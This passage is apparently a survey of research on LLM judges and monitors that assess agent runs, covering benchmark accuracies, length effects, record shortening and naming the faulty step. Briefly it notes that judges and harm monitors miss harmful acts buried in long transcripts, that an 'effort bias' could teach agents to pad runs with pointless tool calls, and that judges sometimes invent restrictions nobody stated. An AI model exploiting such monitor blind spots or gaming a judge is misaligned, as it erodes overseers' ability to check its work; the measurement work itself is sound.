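| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Direct | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 96.0% |
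| GPT-5.4 mini | Tools | 67.4% | 71.1% | 69.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Direct | 85.9% | 47.2% | 66.5% | 94.0% |

The class accuracies in the third and fourth columns are for the hard subset. That subset has 227 successes and 301 failures, so each balanced accuracy on it has a margin of error of roughly three to four points. The 12-point gain for GPT-5.5 and the 7-point loss for Qwen are therefore probably real, but the order of the judges between 76% and 81% is uncertain. An open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, given everything at once, is quite possibly as good overall as the best judge with tools.

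Tools made GPT-5.5 more accurate on both valid and mismatched runs. They mostly made GPT-5.4 mini stricter, since its rejection rate rose 24 percentage points on mismatched runs and its acceptance rate fell 18 points on valid ones. Qwen's acceptance rate on valid runs fell by nearly the same amount, but its rejection rate on mismatched runs rose only 4 points.

The way the subsets were made probably exaggerates how much Qwen loses by using tools. The three models that sorted the items all used tools, and one was an older Qwen, so the hard subset contains items that such judges tend to get wrong. The same bias should favour Qwen with tools on the simple subset, but Qwen without tools still scored 2.4 points higher there. The ranking therefore seems sound, even if the gap is too large.

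The judge also sees very different evidence in the two set-ups. The direct judges got a screenshot for every step, but only at 512 by 332 pixels, which makes small text hard to read. For Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Lù and colleagues also merged four consecutive screenshots into one image. With tools, GPT-5.5 opened an average of only 12 screenshots per recording, and Qwen opened 6. An agentic judge therefore doesn't see most of the recording and relies on the action log to find the relevant screenshots.

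*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges with tools, notes that such a judge must decide when to call a tool, which one to call and whether the result is enough for a verdict. GPT-5.5 may just be better at those decisions. Opening more images does not seem to be enough on its own, since Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 30 per recording and did not measurably outperform its direct version. Opening almost none is clearly bad, as the two Gemma 4 models opened about one screenshot per recording, the minimum the prompt required, and scored below 50% on the hard subset.

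These explanations are still guesses, because switching from direct to agentic judging changes the choice of screenshots, the handling of context and the harness all at once. The harness alone can make a large difference. Lù and colleagues ran Qwen 3.6 27B with the same prompt in three harnesses, and it scored 71.6% in Codex, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands. GPT-5.5 dropped from 80.9% in Codex to 77.2% in OpenCode. Part of such a drop can come from answer formatting, since a missing or malformed verdict counts as an error.

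A smaller comparison on other runs also favours an agentic judge. CUAStepBench has 278 desktop runs with human verdicts, according to SeekJudge's *CUAStepBench Leaderboard*. *SeekJudge* (2026) introduces a trained judge with a threshold that developers can adjust, and compares it with other judges at equal false-acceptance rates. In that comparison, a judge running in Codex accepted more of the successful runs than the trained judge did. But the two judges use different models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of tools either.

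### Equal scores, opposite errors

Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools and direct Qwen 3.6 27B have almost the same balanced accuracy on the hard subset, 77.7% and 77.6%, but they make opposite mistakes. Gemini rejects about a third of the valid runs and accepts a tenth of the mismatched ones, while Qwen rejects 6% and accepts 38.5%. Like Gemini, GPT-5.5 rejects valid runs more often than it accepts mismatched ones. Opus makes both kinds of error about equally often.

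Suppose a developer uses these judges to select training data from 1,000 hard runs, of which 300 succeeded. GPT-5.5 with tools would accept about 215 good runs and 70 bad ones, so a quarter of the selected data would be failures. Direct Qwen would accept 281 good runs and 270 bad ones, so nearly half would be failures. Qwen is a poor filter here, even though its balanced accuracy is only three points lower than GPT-5.5's. It could still be useful as a cheap first pass, because it rarely rejects a good run.

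A judge can read the evidence closely and still falsely reject a run because of a deviation that the reviewers accept. In a task with GitHub and the code editor VS Code, Opus rejected a valid run because the copied project was in a default folder instead of the one named in the instruction. GPT-5.5 and the reviewers considered the task done.

### Cost, length and newer models

GPT-5.5 in Codex cost about $0.40 per recording, Gemini 3.1 Pro $0.62, Claude Opus 4.7 $0.66 and GPT-5.4 mini $0.11. At the GPT-5.5 price, judging 20,000 runs, the size of ClawTrack's pool, would cost about $8,000. Qwen has no charge per request because it runs on the developer's own hardware, though that hardware still costs money. The published costs cover only the judges with tools, so it is unknown how much a direct judge would save.

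Lù and colleagues report how long the recordings are but not how accuracy changes with length. The hard items are barely longer than the simple ones, with medians of 122 and 118 steps, so length alone can't explain the difference in difficulty. But nearly all the items are long, and the benchmark has no matching short recordings. Plan-RewardBench, another test of judges, measures the effect of length directly. Agents already face longer tasks. Runs in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark of desktop and web workflows, average more than 250 steps, while the longest recording in AgentHorizon has 358.

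The strongest judges in AgentHorizon date from the first months of 2026, and their makers have since released newer models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, three Gemini 4 models and Qwen4-Max for that month alone. Nobody appears to have published an AgentHorizon score for any of them, so 80.9%, a result for spring 2026 models, may well be out of date as a measure of the best available judge.

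*WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for desktop agents, already uses GPT-5.5 as an agentic judge, and a co-author spot-checked the model's verdicts against the runs. The spot-check is a sensible precaution because GPT-5.5 rejected 28% of the valid runs in AgentHorizon's hard subset.

### Competent people, near misses

The swapped recordings test one kind of failure, in which someone carries out a slightly different task well. Real agents also get stuck in loops, crash, stall or drift from the task, and AgentHorizon includes none of these failures. Some of them are probably easier to spot than a wrong shape in a logo, so a judge may do better on ordinary agent runs than its score on the hard subset suggests.

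Other real failures may be harder to detect. The recordings contain no final message from an agent, so they can't test whether a judge accepts a confident claim of success, the main problem in Advani's study. The judge also gets only screenshots and actions, whereas one that can inspect the live environment, like those in VeriCUA, could open the exported logo or check the Slack channel.

Reviewers examined the items in several stages, but Lù and colleagues did not measure how often independent annotators agree on the labels. The missing measurement matters less for the pentagon, where the mismatch is plain, than for telling a side effect from a misunderstanding, which depends on how much harm the reviewer sees in an unrequested action. It also makes the false rejection rates less certain, because the reviewers had unresolved doubts about more than a third of the intended successes before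 removing them.

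## Plan-RewardBench: how judges lose accuracy as runs get longer

Unlike AgentHorizon, Plan-RewardBench includes both short and long runs. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected runs of 2 to 64 turns by text-only agents that call tools, then compared judges' accuracy at different lengths.

### Choosing the better of two runs

A judge in Plan-RewardBench gets two attempts at the same task, made with the same tools, and has to pick the better one, so guessing scores 50%. The 1,171 pairs belong to four families of tasks. In 484 pairs, the agent has to plan and carry out a task with several parts. In 361, it has to recover from a setback such as a tool error or an empty result. Another 275 test whether the agent recognises that its tools are irrelevant or lack what the user needs. The last 51 test whether it refuses an unsafe request.

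About 70% of the runs are unedited attempts by a variety of models, and the rest are altered copies. To make some of the hardest pairs, a model took a highly rated run and changed the agent's wording but not the tool calls or their results. For example, the reworded agent might stick to a requirement the user has since changed. In every family except unsafe requests, the better and worse runs have nearly the same average length, so length alone is a weak clue to which run is better.

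Language models labeled which run in each pair was better. A panel of them scored each run from 1 to 5, and Wang and colleagues kept a pair only if a further comparison confirmed which run was better. Two people also compared 291 of the pairs, and their agreement with each other (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for unsafe requests. This agreement is good evidence that one run in a pair is better than the other, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often the two people agreed with the panel.

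The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0% accuracy over seven categories, four of them for planning. The best *scoring model*, which reads one run at a time and gives it a number, reached 69.2%. Even this modest accuracy was useful on a separate test of tool use, where choosing one of an agent's four attempts at random scored 49.3, choosing with Qwen-Plus scored 55.1, and perfect choices would have scored 61.5.

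### Tokens and turns tell different stories

Wang and colleagues first measured length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Accuracy was fairly stable below about 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. It fell most steeply for general-purpose judges, which read both runs in one input, and more gradually for the scoring models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second run hurts the general-purpose judges by doubling their input.

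The sharp fall is probably based on very few pairs, though. The longest single run has 29,622 tokens, so an input above 32,000 must contain two unusually long runs. In four of the seven categories, even the two longest runs add up to less than 22,000 tokens. Every pair above 32,000 must therefore come from hard planning tasks or error recovery, where the average pair has only about 9,000 to 13,000 tokens. With so few pairs, a score below 50% may be due to chance. The scoring models never received an input that long, which may be why their accuracy declined more gently.

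Counting turns instead of tokens gives almost the opposite picture:

| Turns | General-purpose judges | Scoring models | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% | 3.4 |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% | 4.5 |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% | 7.0 |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% | 6.4 |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% | 13.8 |

Here the general-purpose judges do better on the longest runs than on the shortest, while the scoring models fall almost to chance. The low scores in the first row probably come more from the tasks than from length, since the pairs about irrelevant or missing tools average only 2.2 turns and most judges find them difficult. The last row may contain an error. Wang and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 57.5% for it, but the midpoint of its two columns is 58.9%, and in the other rows the overall accuracy equals the midpoint.

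Judges' accuracy also differs widely on the same pairs. In multi-turn planning, the average run grows from about 3,400 tokens in the easy category to 6,500 in the hard one. GPT-5's accuracy drops from 64.0% to 45.8%, while Qwen-Plus stays between 68% and 69%. The hard category has only 73 pairs, so GPT-5's score there isn't clearly below chance, but luck is unlikely to explain why it trails Qwen-Plus by 23 points. GPT-5 is also unlikely to have been overloaded, since a pair of these runs totals about 13,000 tokens, which is a small input for it.

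### Why accuracy might fall

The pairs in Plan-RewardBench have at most about 47,000 tokens, which easily fit in the context window of current general-purpose judges, the largest input the model can take. Running out of room is the simplest explanation for lower accuracy on longer runs, but it probably doesn't apply to these judges. It may apply to some scoring models, because two of them derive from Gemma 2 and the original Llama 3, whose standard window is 8,192 tokens. Some traces in TRAIL, a benchmark of software traces, also exceed the judge's window. When a run doesn't fit, the software has to cut something or return an error, so accuracy should hold up to the limit and drop abruptly beyond it.

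Even a judge that receives the whole run can overlook a decisive line in the middle. If so, moving that line to the beginning or end should restore the correct verdict, but Plan-RewardBench does not test this. Routine steps may also make the evidence easier to miss, wherever it appears, which is one argument for checking milestones along the run.

Sometimes the user changes a requirement partway through, and the judge keeps applying the old one. Wang and colleagues found that weak judges often preferred a run that completed the original plan to one that followed the new instructions. If this is the main problem, accuracy should depend more on the number of changes than on the number of tokens, and repeating the current requirements at the end of the input should help. Wang and colleagues saw a similar failure with unsafe requests, where judges often overlooked an unsafe final reply after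 a long stretch of harmless help. In one benchmark example, more than 30 messages about hospital software come before a request to disable a badge check on patient kiosks. The researchers don't say how common either failure is.

Finally, long runs may come from harder tasks or fail more often. A judge that accepts nearly every run will look accurate on short tasks that agents usually complete and inaccurate on long ones that they usually fail, even if it judges both equally badly. Comparing pairs avoids this problem because every pair has one better and one worse run. The effect of difficulty is harder to remove. Wang and colleagues classified planning tasks as hard based partly on how many turns they had and partly on how complex their constraints were, so length and difficulty rise together by design.

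Plan-RewardBench's results therefore rule out a changing failure rate as the cause of the drop in accuracy. For the general-purpose judges, they also rule out inputs too long for the context window. They don't show whether judges overlook evidence, forget changes, or simply find longer runs harder to judge. Nor do they show that reading two runs at once causes the steeper fall, because the general-purpose judges and the scoring models are different models. Testing that would require the same judge to score runs singly and in pairs.

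### The same fault in a longer run

A controlled test starts with a faulty run and its clean parent, as in Mohammadi's support-desk experiment, and adds the same harmless steps to both. The task and the fault don't change, so any fall in Δ must come from the extra length. The experimenter can then keep the length fixed and move the fault to see whether its position matters. Some faults can't be moved freely, such as a missing eligibility check, which is a fault only if the check is missing before the refund.

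*Classifier context rot* reports such a test on transcripts of coding agents. Judges missed the same harmful act more often as the amount of harmless activity around it grew, and most often when the act was in the middle of the transcript. *Paranoid Monitors* also uses artificially lengthened runs, and it found that above 30,000 tokens, standard judges gave sound runs higher suspicion scores than bad ones. Length alone can therefore impair a judge, but it doesn't always make the judge more lenient. Both studies tested how well judges detect harmful behaviour, so they don't show how large the effect would be for a judge deciding whether a task is complete.

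Comparisons of naturally short and long runs are much harder to interpret. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of how soon judges notice an agent going wrong, a language-model judge scored 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps and 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. Twenty steps are unlikely to overload a modern model. A static analyser in the same test fell by a larger proportion, from 0.34 to 0.18, even though the length of a text doesn't affect how it applies its fixed rules. Much of the decline therefore probably comes from the longer runs being harder to judge.

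*StepShield* also has a cleaner comparison, which uses the same runs but varies how much of the history the judge sees for each action. The early-detection score was 0.52 with only the current step, 0.59 with the five preceding steps added, and 0.55 with the entire history. The drop from 0.59 to 0.55 is small, but harder runs can't explain it.

Faults in the middle of a run are sometimes easier to find than early ones. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a system that looks for the decisive error in failed runs by coding agents. The system found 54–57% of the errors that occurred mid-run but only 19–26% of those in the first fifth. The proposed explanation is that a mid-run error stands out against the correct steps before it, while an early one often lies in a plan and has no visible effect until much later. This is consistent with the finding about harmful acts, since early and late errors in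 real runs tend to be of different kinds. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) suggests that run length reduces accuracy more when a judge must name the faulty step than when it judges single steps.

### Do judges prefer the longer run?

A judge that compares two runs might take length as a sign of quality. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a direct test of this. A program adds redundant, repeated steps to the end of a correct run, and the experimenter counts how often the judge prefers the padded version to the original. The padded run is worse by construction, so an unbiased judge should almost never choose it.

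KC defines this test of bias towards long runs but reports no results from it, so *BabelJudge* provides no evidence yet that judges of agent runs have this bias. The published measurements are for ordinary text answers padded with repeated sentences, and come from a single small judge, Qwen2.5 7B. It chose the padded answer in 7.5% of comparisons in English (3 of 40), 17.5% in both Arabic and Swahili (7 of 40 each), and 25% in Hindi (10 of 40). The Hindi figure was the only one higher than the judge's average error rate over all the kinds of damage that KC tested, such as missing sentences and altered numbers.

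Plan-RewardBench has some evidence of a related bias. Wang and colleagues found that on tasks where tools didn't help, judges often marked down a direct answer and rewarded an agent that made unnecessary tool calls. They call this an "effort bias" but don't say how often it occurred. An agent trained on such verdicts could learn to pad its runs with pointless calls.

### Judging a shortened run

If long inputs make judges less accurate, one remedy could be to shorten them, for instance by replacing the early steps with a summary, as long as what remains still supports the right verdict. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested how often hiding part of a run changes a correct verdict.

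They took 2,203 items from four benchmarks, including 441 pairs from Plan-RewardBench, and showed each one both in full and with part of the record hidden, keeping the run, the question and the judge the same. In the version they call *compaction*, a marker replaces the earlier history but the recent steps remain, including the last tool call and its result. In two other versions, the marker replaces a block of tool calls, as if the system had bundled them into one action or delegated them to another agent. Seven models judged the items under four sets of instructions.

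Of the verdicts that were correct on the full record, 20.3% became wrong or missing after compaction, compared with about 31% in each of the other versions. After compaction, 12.2% were wrong and 8.0% were missing, with the missing ones mostly from judges whose instructions let them abstain.

Some of these losses are noise. In a smaller test with two models, asking again with the same shortened record recovered 23–33% of the lost verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a direct judge, lost 42.7% of its correct verdicts on Plan-RewardBench after compaction, but its balanced accuracy on the full pairs was only 52.7%, so many of those correct verdicts must have been lucky guesses.

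The missing evidence still matters a great deal. In the same smaller test, restoring the names and order of the hidden actions recovered 34–54% of the lost verdicts, while restoring the exact record recovered 74–83%. A list of the agent's actions is therefore a poor substitute for the details of each call and its result.

Hiding steps also makes the judge much more likely to wrongly accept a bad run than to wrongly reject a good one. On the two benchmarks with a clear positive and negative verdict, across all three ways of hiding steps, the direct judge accepted 41.3% of the bad runs it had correctly rejected when shown every step, but rejected only 6.6% of the good runs it had correctly accepted. Hiding steps can remove the only sign of a fault, leaving the judge no reason to reject the run.

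The effect could be severe for a developer selecting training data. The judge in the first section's table correctly accepted 34 good runs and rejected 45 bad ones, with a precision of 69%. If the same rates applied to it and its existing mistakes didn't change, it would still accept about 32 of those good runs but would also accept about 19 of the 45 bad ones, lowering its precision to just under 50%.

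Letting the judge abstain reduces false acceptances but leaves more runs without a verdict. When Sheshanarayana and Goli told judges to check first whether the evidence was sufficient, the rate of newly accepted bad runs fell to 29.4%. But these judges gave a usable verdict on only 80.4% of shortened records, compared with 97.0% of full ones. An abstention is useful if someone can open the full record. Judges that could request the hidden steps did so for only 24.3% of shortened records. They accepted fewer bad runs than the direct judge, at 26.2%, but rejected twice as many good ones, at 13.1%.

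The study measures only the harm from shortening runs. Its loss rate leaves out verdicts that were wrong on the full run and became right on the shorter one, so the results can't show whether shortening helps or hurts overall. Shortening could help more on runs of 100,000 tokens than on Plan-RewardBench pairs, which a judge can easily read in full.

A written summary might preserve the decisive fact, or leave it out less noticeably than a marker would. In the hotel booking, a summary of the first 40 steps could truthfully state that the agent had set the "refundable only" filter and selected a room under €150. A judge would then have less reason to suspect a problem than if it had seen a gap in the record. Keeping only the latest steps is also risky, because the early steps that a developer is most likely to cut may be where the run went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026)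 cites an analysis of 1,794 coding runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

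## Who&amp;When and AgentProcessBench: can a judge name the faulty step?

A developer who learns that a run failed still has to find the step that went wrong, a task researchers call *failure attribution*. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a data set for this task, Who&When, which researchers have used to test many later methods.

Who&When has logs of 184 failed runs by *multi-agent systems*, in which several language models with different roles, such as a planner and a web surfer, work on one task and exchange messages. Of these logs, 126 are short and come from systems that an algorithm designed. The other 58 come from a system that people designed, and the longest has 130 steps. In each log, annotators marked the agent responsible for the failure and the step at which it made the *decisive error*.

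### What makes an error decisive

An action in a failed run is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, and letting the run continue from there, would have led to success. In symbols, let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the run that results from correcting the action at step t. The error at step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. When several steps qualify, the earliest is labeled as the decisive error.

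Because nobody reran the logs with the corrections, the annotators had to predict what would have happened. They were unsure about a notable share of their labels.

The hotel booking shows why. The "refundable only" box comes unticked at step 23, after a sensible click. The agent makes its first mistake at step 24, when it carries on without ticking the box again. At step 38 it chooses the wrong room, when choosing a refundable one could still have saved the booking. The definition points to step 24, but one annotator might pick step 23 and another step 38. A judge that named step 38 would get no credit for exact-step accuracy, although its answer would help the developer.

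Other researchers define the target differently. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes the decisive step from the *origin*, the earliest point where the run departed from a correct state in a way that led to the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) uses a set of contributing steps instead of a single one.

The choice of which step counts as the faulty one can matter more than how well the judge reads the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes tests on runs where the agent often failed by leaving something out. The labels usually marked the late step at which the agent gave up, while a GPT-4o judge tended to name an earlier cause. The judge did worse than a rule that always names the last step. When the prompt explained which step counted, the judge's accuracy rose to 85% on one set of runs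 and 31% on another, but the last-step rule still did better on both.

### Three ways to search a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures:

- **All at once.** The judge reads the user's request and the whole log, then names an agent and a step in one answer.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads the log from the start and decides after each new step whether that step contains an error that could derail the task. The search ends at the first yes.
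- **Halving** (binary search). The judge reads the log and decides which half contains the decisive error. It then gets only that half and chooses again, until one step remains.

The judge in the main test was GPT-4o. The figures below average its results with and without the task's correct answer in the prompt.

| Procedure | Responsible agent, all logs | Exact step, algorithm-designed systems | Exact step, human-designed system | Tokens per log, human-designed system |
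|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 13.0% | 4.4% | 17,000 |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 20.4% | 7.9% | 88,000 |
| Halving | 40.5% | 20.3% | 6.9% | 35,000 |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 19.1% | 4.2% | – |

Reading the whole log at once was best for finding the responsible agent but worst for finding the exact step. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time on average across the two kinds of system. The short logs have so few steps that a random guess is right 19.1% of the time. Two of the procedures barely beat that, and reading the whole log at once did worse than guessing.

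Giving the judge the task's correct answer raised the step-by-step result from 15.3% to 25.5% on the short logs. It didn't help on the logs from the human-designed system, where the result was 7.0% with the answer and 8.8% without it. In practice, developers often don't have a correct answer to supply.

Zhang and colleagues also combined two procedures. The judge first read the whole log and named an agent, then went through only that agent's steps one by one. This method found the exact step in 12.3% of the logs from the human-designed system and used about 149,000 tokens per log. Accuracy fell as logs got longer, and it fell more for the exact step than for the responsible agent.

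### The arithmetic for 64 steps

For a log of 64 steps, reading everything at once takes one call. Repeatedly halving the log takes six calls, because 64 is 2⁶, and the judge reads 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 126 steps in total. Going step by step takes up to 64 calls. Each call includes all the steps so far, so the judge may read 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 steps, over 32 times as many as in a single reading.

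The token counts in the table fit this arithmetic. Halving used about twice as many tokens as reading all at once. Going step by step used only about five times as many, because the search stops at the first step the judge flags.

Halving takes little compute, but the judge can't recover from a wrong decision because it never sees the discarded half again. If each decision is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. To be right 90% of the time overall, the judge would need about 98.3% accuracy on each decision.

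In practice, the judge's decisions are unlikely to be independent or equally hard. The later ones involve fewer steps, which should make them easier, but the judge also has less context. In the 60-step hotel run, a judge that correctly picks steps 1–30 and then steps 16–30 can no longer see step 14, where the agent ticked the box, or step 38, where the room turned out to be non-refundable. Those two steps made the problem obvious. Without them, the judge may still notice the empty box because it has the user's request.

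To find the decisive error, a step-by-step judge has to pass every sound step before it and then flag the error itself. Suppose the judge passes 98% of sound steps and flags 90% of decisive errors. The probability that it finds an error at step 10 is 0.98⁹ × 0.9, or 75%. For an error at step 40, that falls to 41%. If the judge passed only 90% of sound steps, it would find the error at step 40 about 1.5% of the time. The judge also never sees later steps, so it can't check whether the agent went on to fix a mistake.

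A judge that reads the whole trajectory at once avoids this accumulation of errors and sees both causes and consequences. But it has to pick one of 64 positions, and it can do so without examining each one.

### Newer models, and following the dependencies

GPT-4o is an old model by now. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, reran the three procedures with three newer models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max) and compared them with later methods, including their own, DeFA. The ranges below cover the three models:

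| Method | Responsible agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.0–62.5% | 14.7–17.9% | 60.9–72.8% |
| Step by step | 41.3–46.7% | 22.3–27.2% | 59.2–60.9% |
| Halving | 54.9–64.1% | 31.5–37.5% | 60.9–64.7% |
| ErrorProbe | 57.6–59.8% | 36.4–43.5% | 61.4–65.2% |
| DeFA | 68.5–72.3% | 48.9–52.7% | 69.0–71.7% |

Halving now clearly beats going step by step with all three models, but the 90% in the example above was too high. Most of the logs are short enough to need only about three halvings. If all three decisions are right about 35% of the time, each one is right about 70% of the time. At that rate, six decisions would all be right only about 12% of the time.

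DeFA assumes that an error causes harm through the later steps that use its result. A model first works out how the steps depend on each other. Some dependencies follow from the format of the log, such as a tool request and its result, while others come from the content, such as a calculation that uses a number from an earlier page. DeFA splits a long log into segments, and the model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the rest.

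The model then lists suspicious steps. It traces each one back to its sources and forward to its effects, noting whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected the problem. Finally, it compares the candidates, considering for each whether the agent had a correct alternative and whether taking it would have made the run succeed.

In one log, a web-surfing agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16 an assistant compares two top-ten lists, and at step 19 the system reports that they share five films. The correct answer is six. The assistant left out *Demon Slayer*, which is in the table from step 12, so the error must have occurred after that step and before the wrong answer first appears at step 19. DeFA identifies step 16 as the faulty step, which matches the label.

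With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 52.7% of the logs, compared with 43.5% for the next best method, ErrorProbe. DeFA averaged 8.7 calls per log and ErrorProbe 6.9, a difference that seems too small to explain the gain. A test that removed parts of DeFA suggests that tracing effects helps. When Deng and colleagues kept every candidate step and its evidence but hid the links between them from the final stage, accuracy fell to 40.2%. Accuracy was 44.6% without segments.

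The final stage also causes most of DeFA's errors. The labelled step was among the candidates in 83.2% of the logs, but the model picked the wrong candidate in more than a third of those logs.

DeFA's lead depends on requiring the exact step. If any answer within three steps of the fault counts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 72.8% when it reads the whole log at once and 69.0% with DeFA. A developer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may get about as much from one call as from DeFA's nine. But this test is lenient on short logs, because three steps either way can cover most of a ten-step run.

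On runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact faulty step 17.2% of the time, the best result of any method. That is probably 5 correct answers in 29 logs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 36%, and even 36% would be poor. The median AgentHorizon recording has 121 steps, which is near the upper end of these lengths.

### Errors that give themselves away

DeFA did much better on *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. Its builders replayed the start of a successful run and then injected an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that the error caused to fail. The labels are therefore more reliable than those in Who&When, because they are based on an actual change of outcome instead of an annotator's prediction.

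On 300 of the text runs, DeFA found the exact step in 80.3%. Three models that read each run all at once found it in 68–72%, compared with 15–18% when they did the same on Who&When. The benchmark therefore affected accuracy far more than the method did.

Injected errors may be easier to find because they look out of place. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step separately, so it can't compare a claim with an earlier observation. Two of the eight agent systems behind the text runs record the agent's reasoning. Using only that reasoning, the classifier found the injected step in 100% of runs from one system and 95.2% of runs from the other, which supplies about half of all the text runs.

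In the first system, the agent's reasoning also stops at the injected error in 310 of 311 runs, so a rule that names the last step with any reasoning is almost always right. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the later steps also contained reasoning. Untrained judges lost at most 9 points. DeFA wasn't trained on the labels either, so its 80.3% probably doesn't come from this shortcut. But that score is still only weak evidence that DeFA could find the errors that agents make on their own.

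Xu and Gao also compared injected and natural failures in another benchmark. A word-based classifier named the right step in 65.7% of the injected failures but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 named it in 48.1% of the injected failures and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two kinds of failure came from different mixes of tasks, which accounts for some of the gap, but a developer choosing a judge should still test it on natural failures.

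### Labelling every step

*AgentProcessBench* has a label for every step. Five models attempted the same 200 tasks, which include web research, calls to software functions and customer service. This produced 1,000 runs, of which 472 succeeded, with 8,509 agent steps. Two people labelled each step independently:

- **+1 (helpful)** for a correct step that clearly advances the task, including one that corrects an earlier mistake;
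- **0 (neutral)** for a reasonable step with little or no clear effect, such as opening a valid link that returns an error;
- **−1 (harmful)** for a step that is wrong or counterproductive, such as misreading a tool's output, breaking a policy or repeating a failed action unchanged.

Every step that depends on an earlier harmful step also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unaffected by it. Unlike the rule for mathematics in the first section, this rule gives the agent credit for recovering. In the hotel run, the −1 labels would end when the agent ticked the box again.

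The annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767. They could see suggested labels from three language models, which may have raised their agreement. But their final labels matched each model's on only 67–72% of the steps, so they didn't simply copy the suggestions.

The researchers then tested 20 judges. *Step accuracy* is the share of all steps on which the judge's label matches the human label. *First-error accuracy* is the share of runs in which the judge puts its first −1 on the same step as the annotators did, or correctly gives no −1.

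| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, without thinking | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, with thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, with thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |

The step accuracies are less impressive than they look. Based on the published number of steps and the share with each label, a judge that called every step helpful would score about 63%, and several of the smaller judges scored lower. On the function-calling tasks, that judge would score about 77%, and only three of the 20 judges scored higher. The newest of the 20 judges date from late 2025 and early 2026, so current models may do better.

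First-error accuracy was lower than step accuracy for nearly every judge, partly because steps that depend on an earlier error are also labeled wrong. Suppose the first error in a 12-step run is at step 4 and every later step depends on it. A judge that marks only steps 6 to 12 as wrong gets 10 of the 12 labels right, a step accuracy of 83%, but gets no credit for finding the first error.

The gap between step accuracy and first-error accuracy widens in long runs. On the longest quarter of runs from each source, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the judge, and first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22. A longer run gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm before the real error. It also tends to have more harmful steps after the error, which are easier to label. The mix of runs may contribute too, because failed runs are longer than successful ones in three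 of the four sources. The longest quarter therefore probably contains fewer clean runs, which a judge can get right by flagging nothing.

### How judges mislabel steps

Both judges that the researchers examined most closely leaned towards calling steps helpful. The researchers sorted the judges' common mistakes into five types but don't say how often each occurred.

Three of the types are oversights. The judge misses a wrong fact or a policy breach, especially a small one in a long text. Or it misses faulty reasoning, such as an agent that keeps trying the same failed approach. Or it overlooks a tool error, such as a call with the wrong syntax or to the wrong tool. In one run from the benchmark, the agent accepts a customer's claim without looking it up. The reply may read well, so the judge has to notice that a check is missing.

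The fourth type is the opposite mistake, where a judge marks a correct step as wrong because it reads too much into the rules. It may treat a preference as a requirement or invent a restriction that nobody stated. If it applies the benchmark's rule about later steps, one such mistake can lead it to label a long series of sound steps as harmful. Telling a judge to be stricter would probably reduce the oversights but cause more errors of this type.

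The last type concerns exploration. Suppose an agent searches for a hotel's cancellation policy and finds nothing. A second search with different words is reasonable and may deserve a 0. A third search that repeats the first deserves a −1. But if the task is to find every hotel that meets certain conditions, the user may need a long series of similar searches, and each one could be a +1. The same action can get any of the three labels, depending on what the agent already knew and what the task requires. Sometimes the value of a search becomes clear only much later, when the agent uses its result.

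Judges were prompted to assess each step using only the information available at the time. That is fair to the agent, but it makes the question different from the one in Who&When, where the label depends on what would have saved the run. The first harmful step and the decisive error are often the same step, but they can differ. For example, an agent might misread a date at step 5 (the first harmful step), correct it at step 8, and then at step 20 make the mistake that causes the run to fail (the decisive error).

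### Why a named step does not settle completion

Every run in Who&When failed, so the judge never has to decide whether anything went wrong, and the benchmark can't measure false rejection. A judge that reads the whole run at once and must name a faulty step would name one even in a flawless run. Newer methods also start with a run known to have failed. *RecordRoute* (2026) takes one as input, and the prompt in *CoLFA* (2026) states that the run failed and includes the correct answer.

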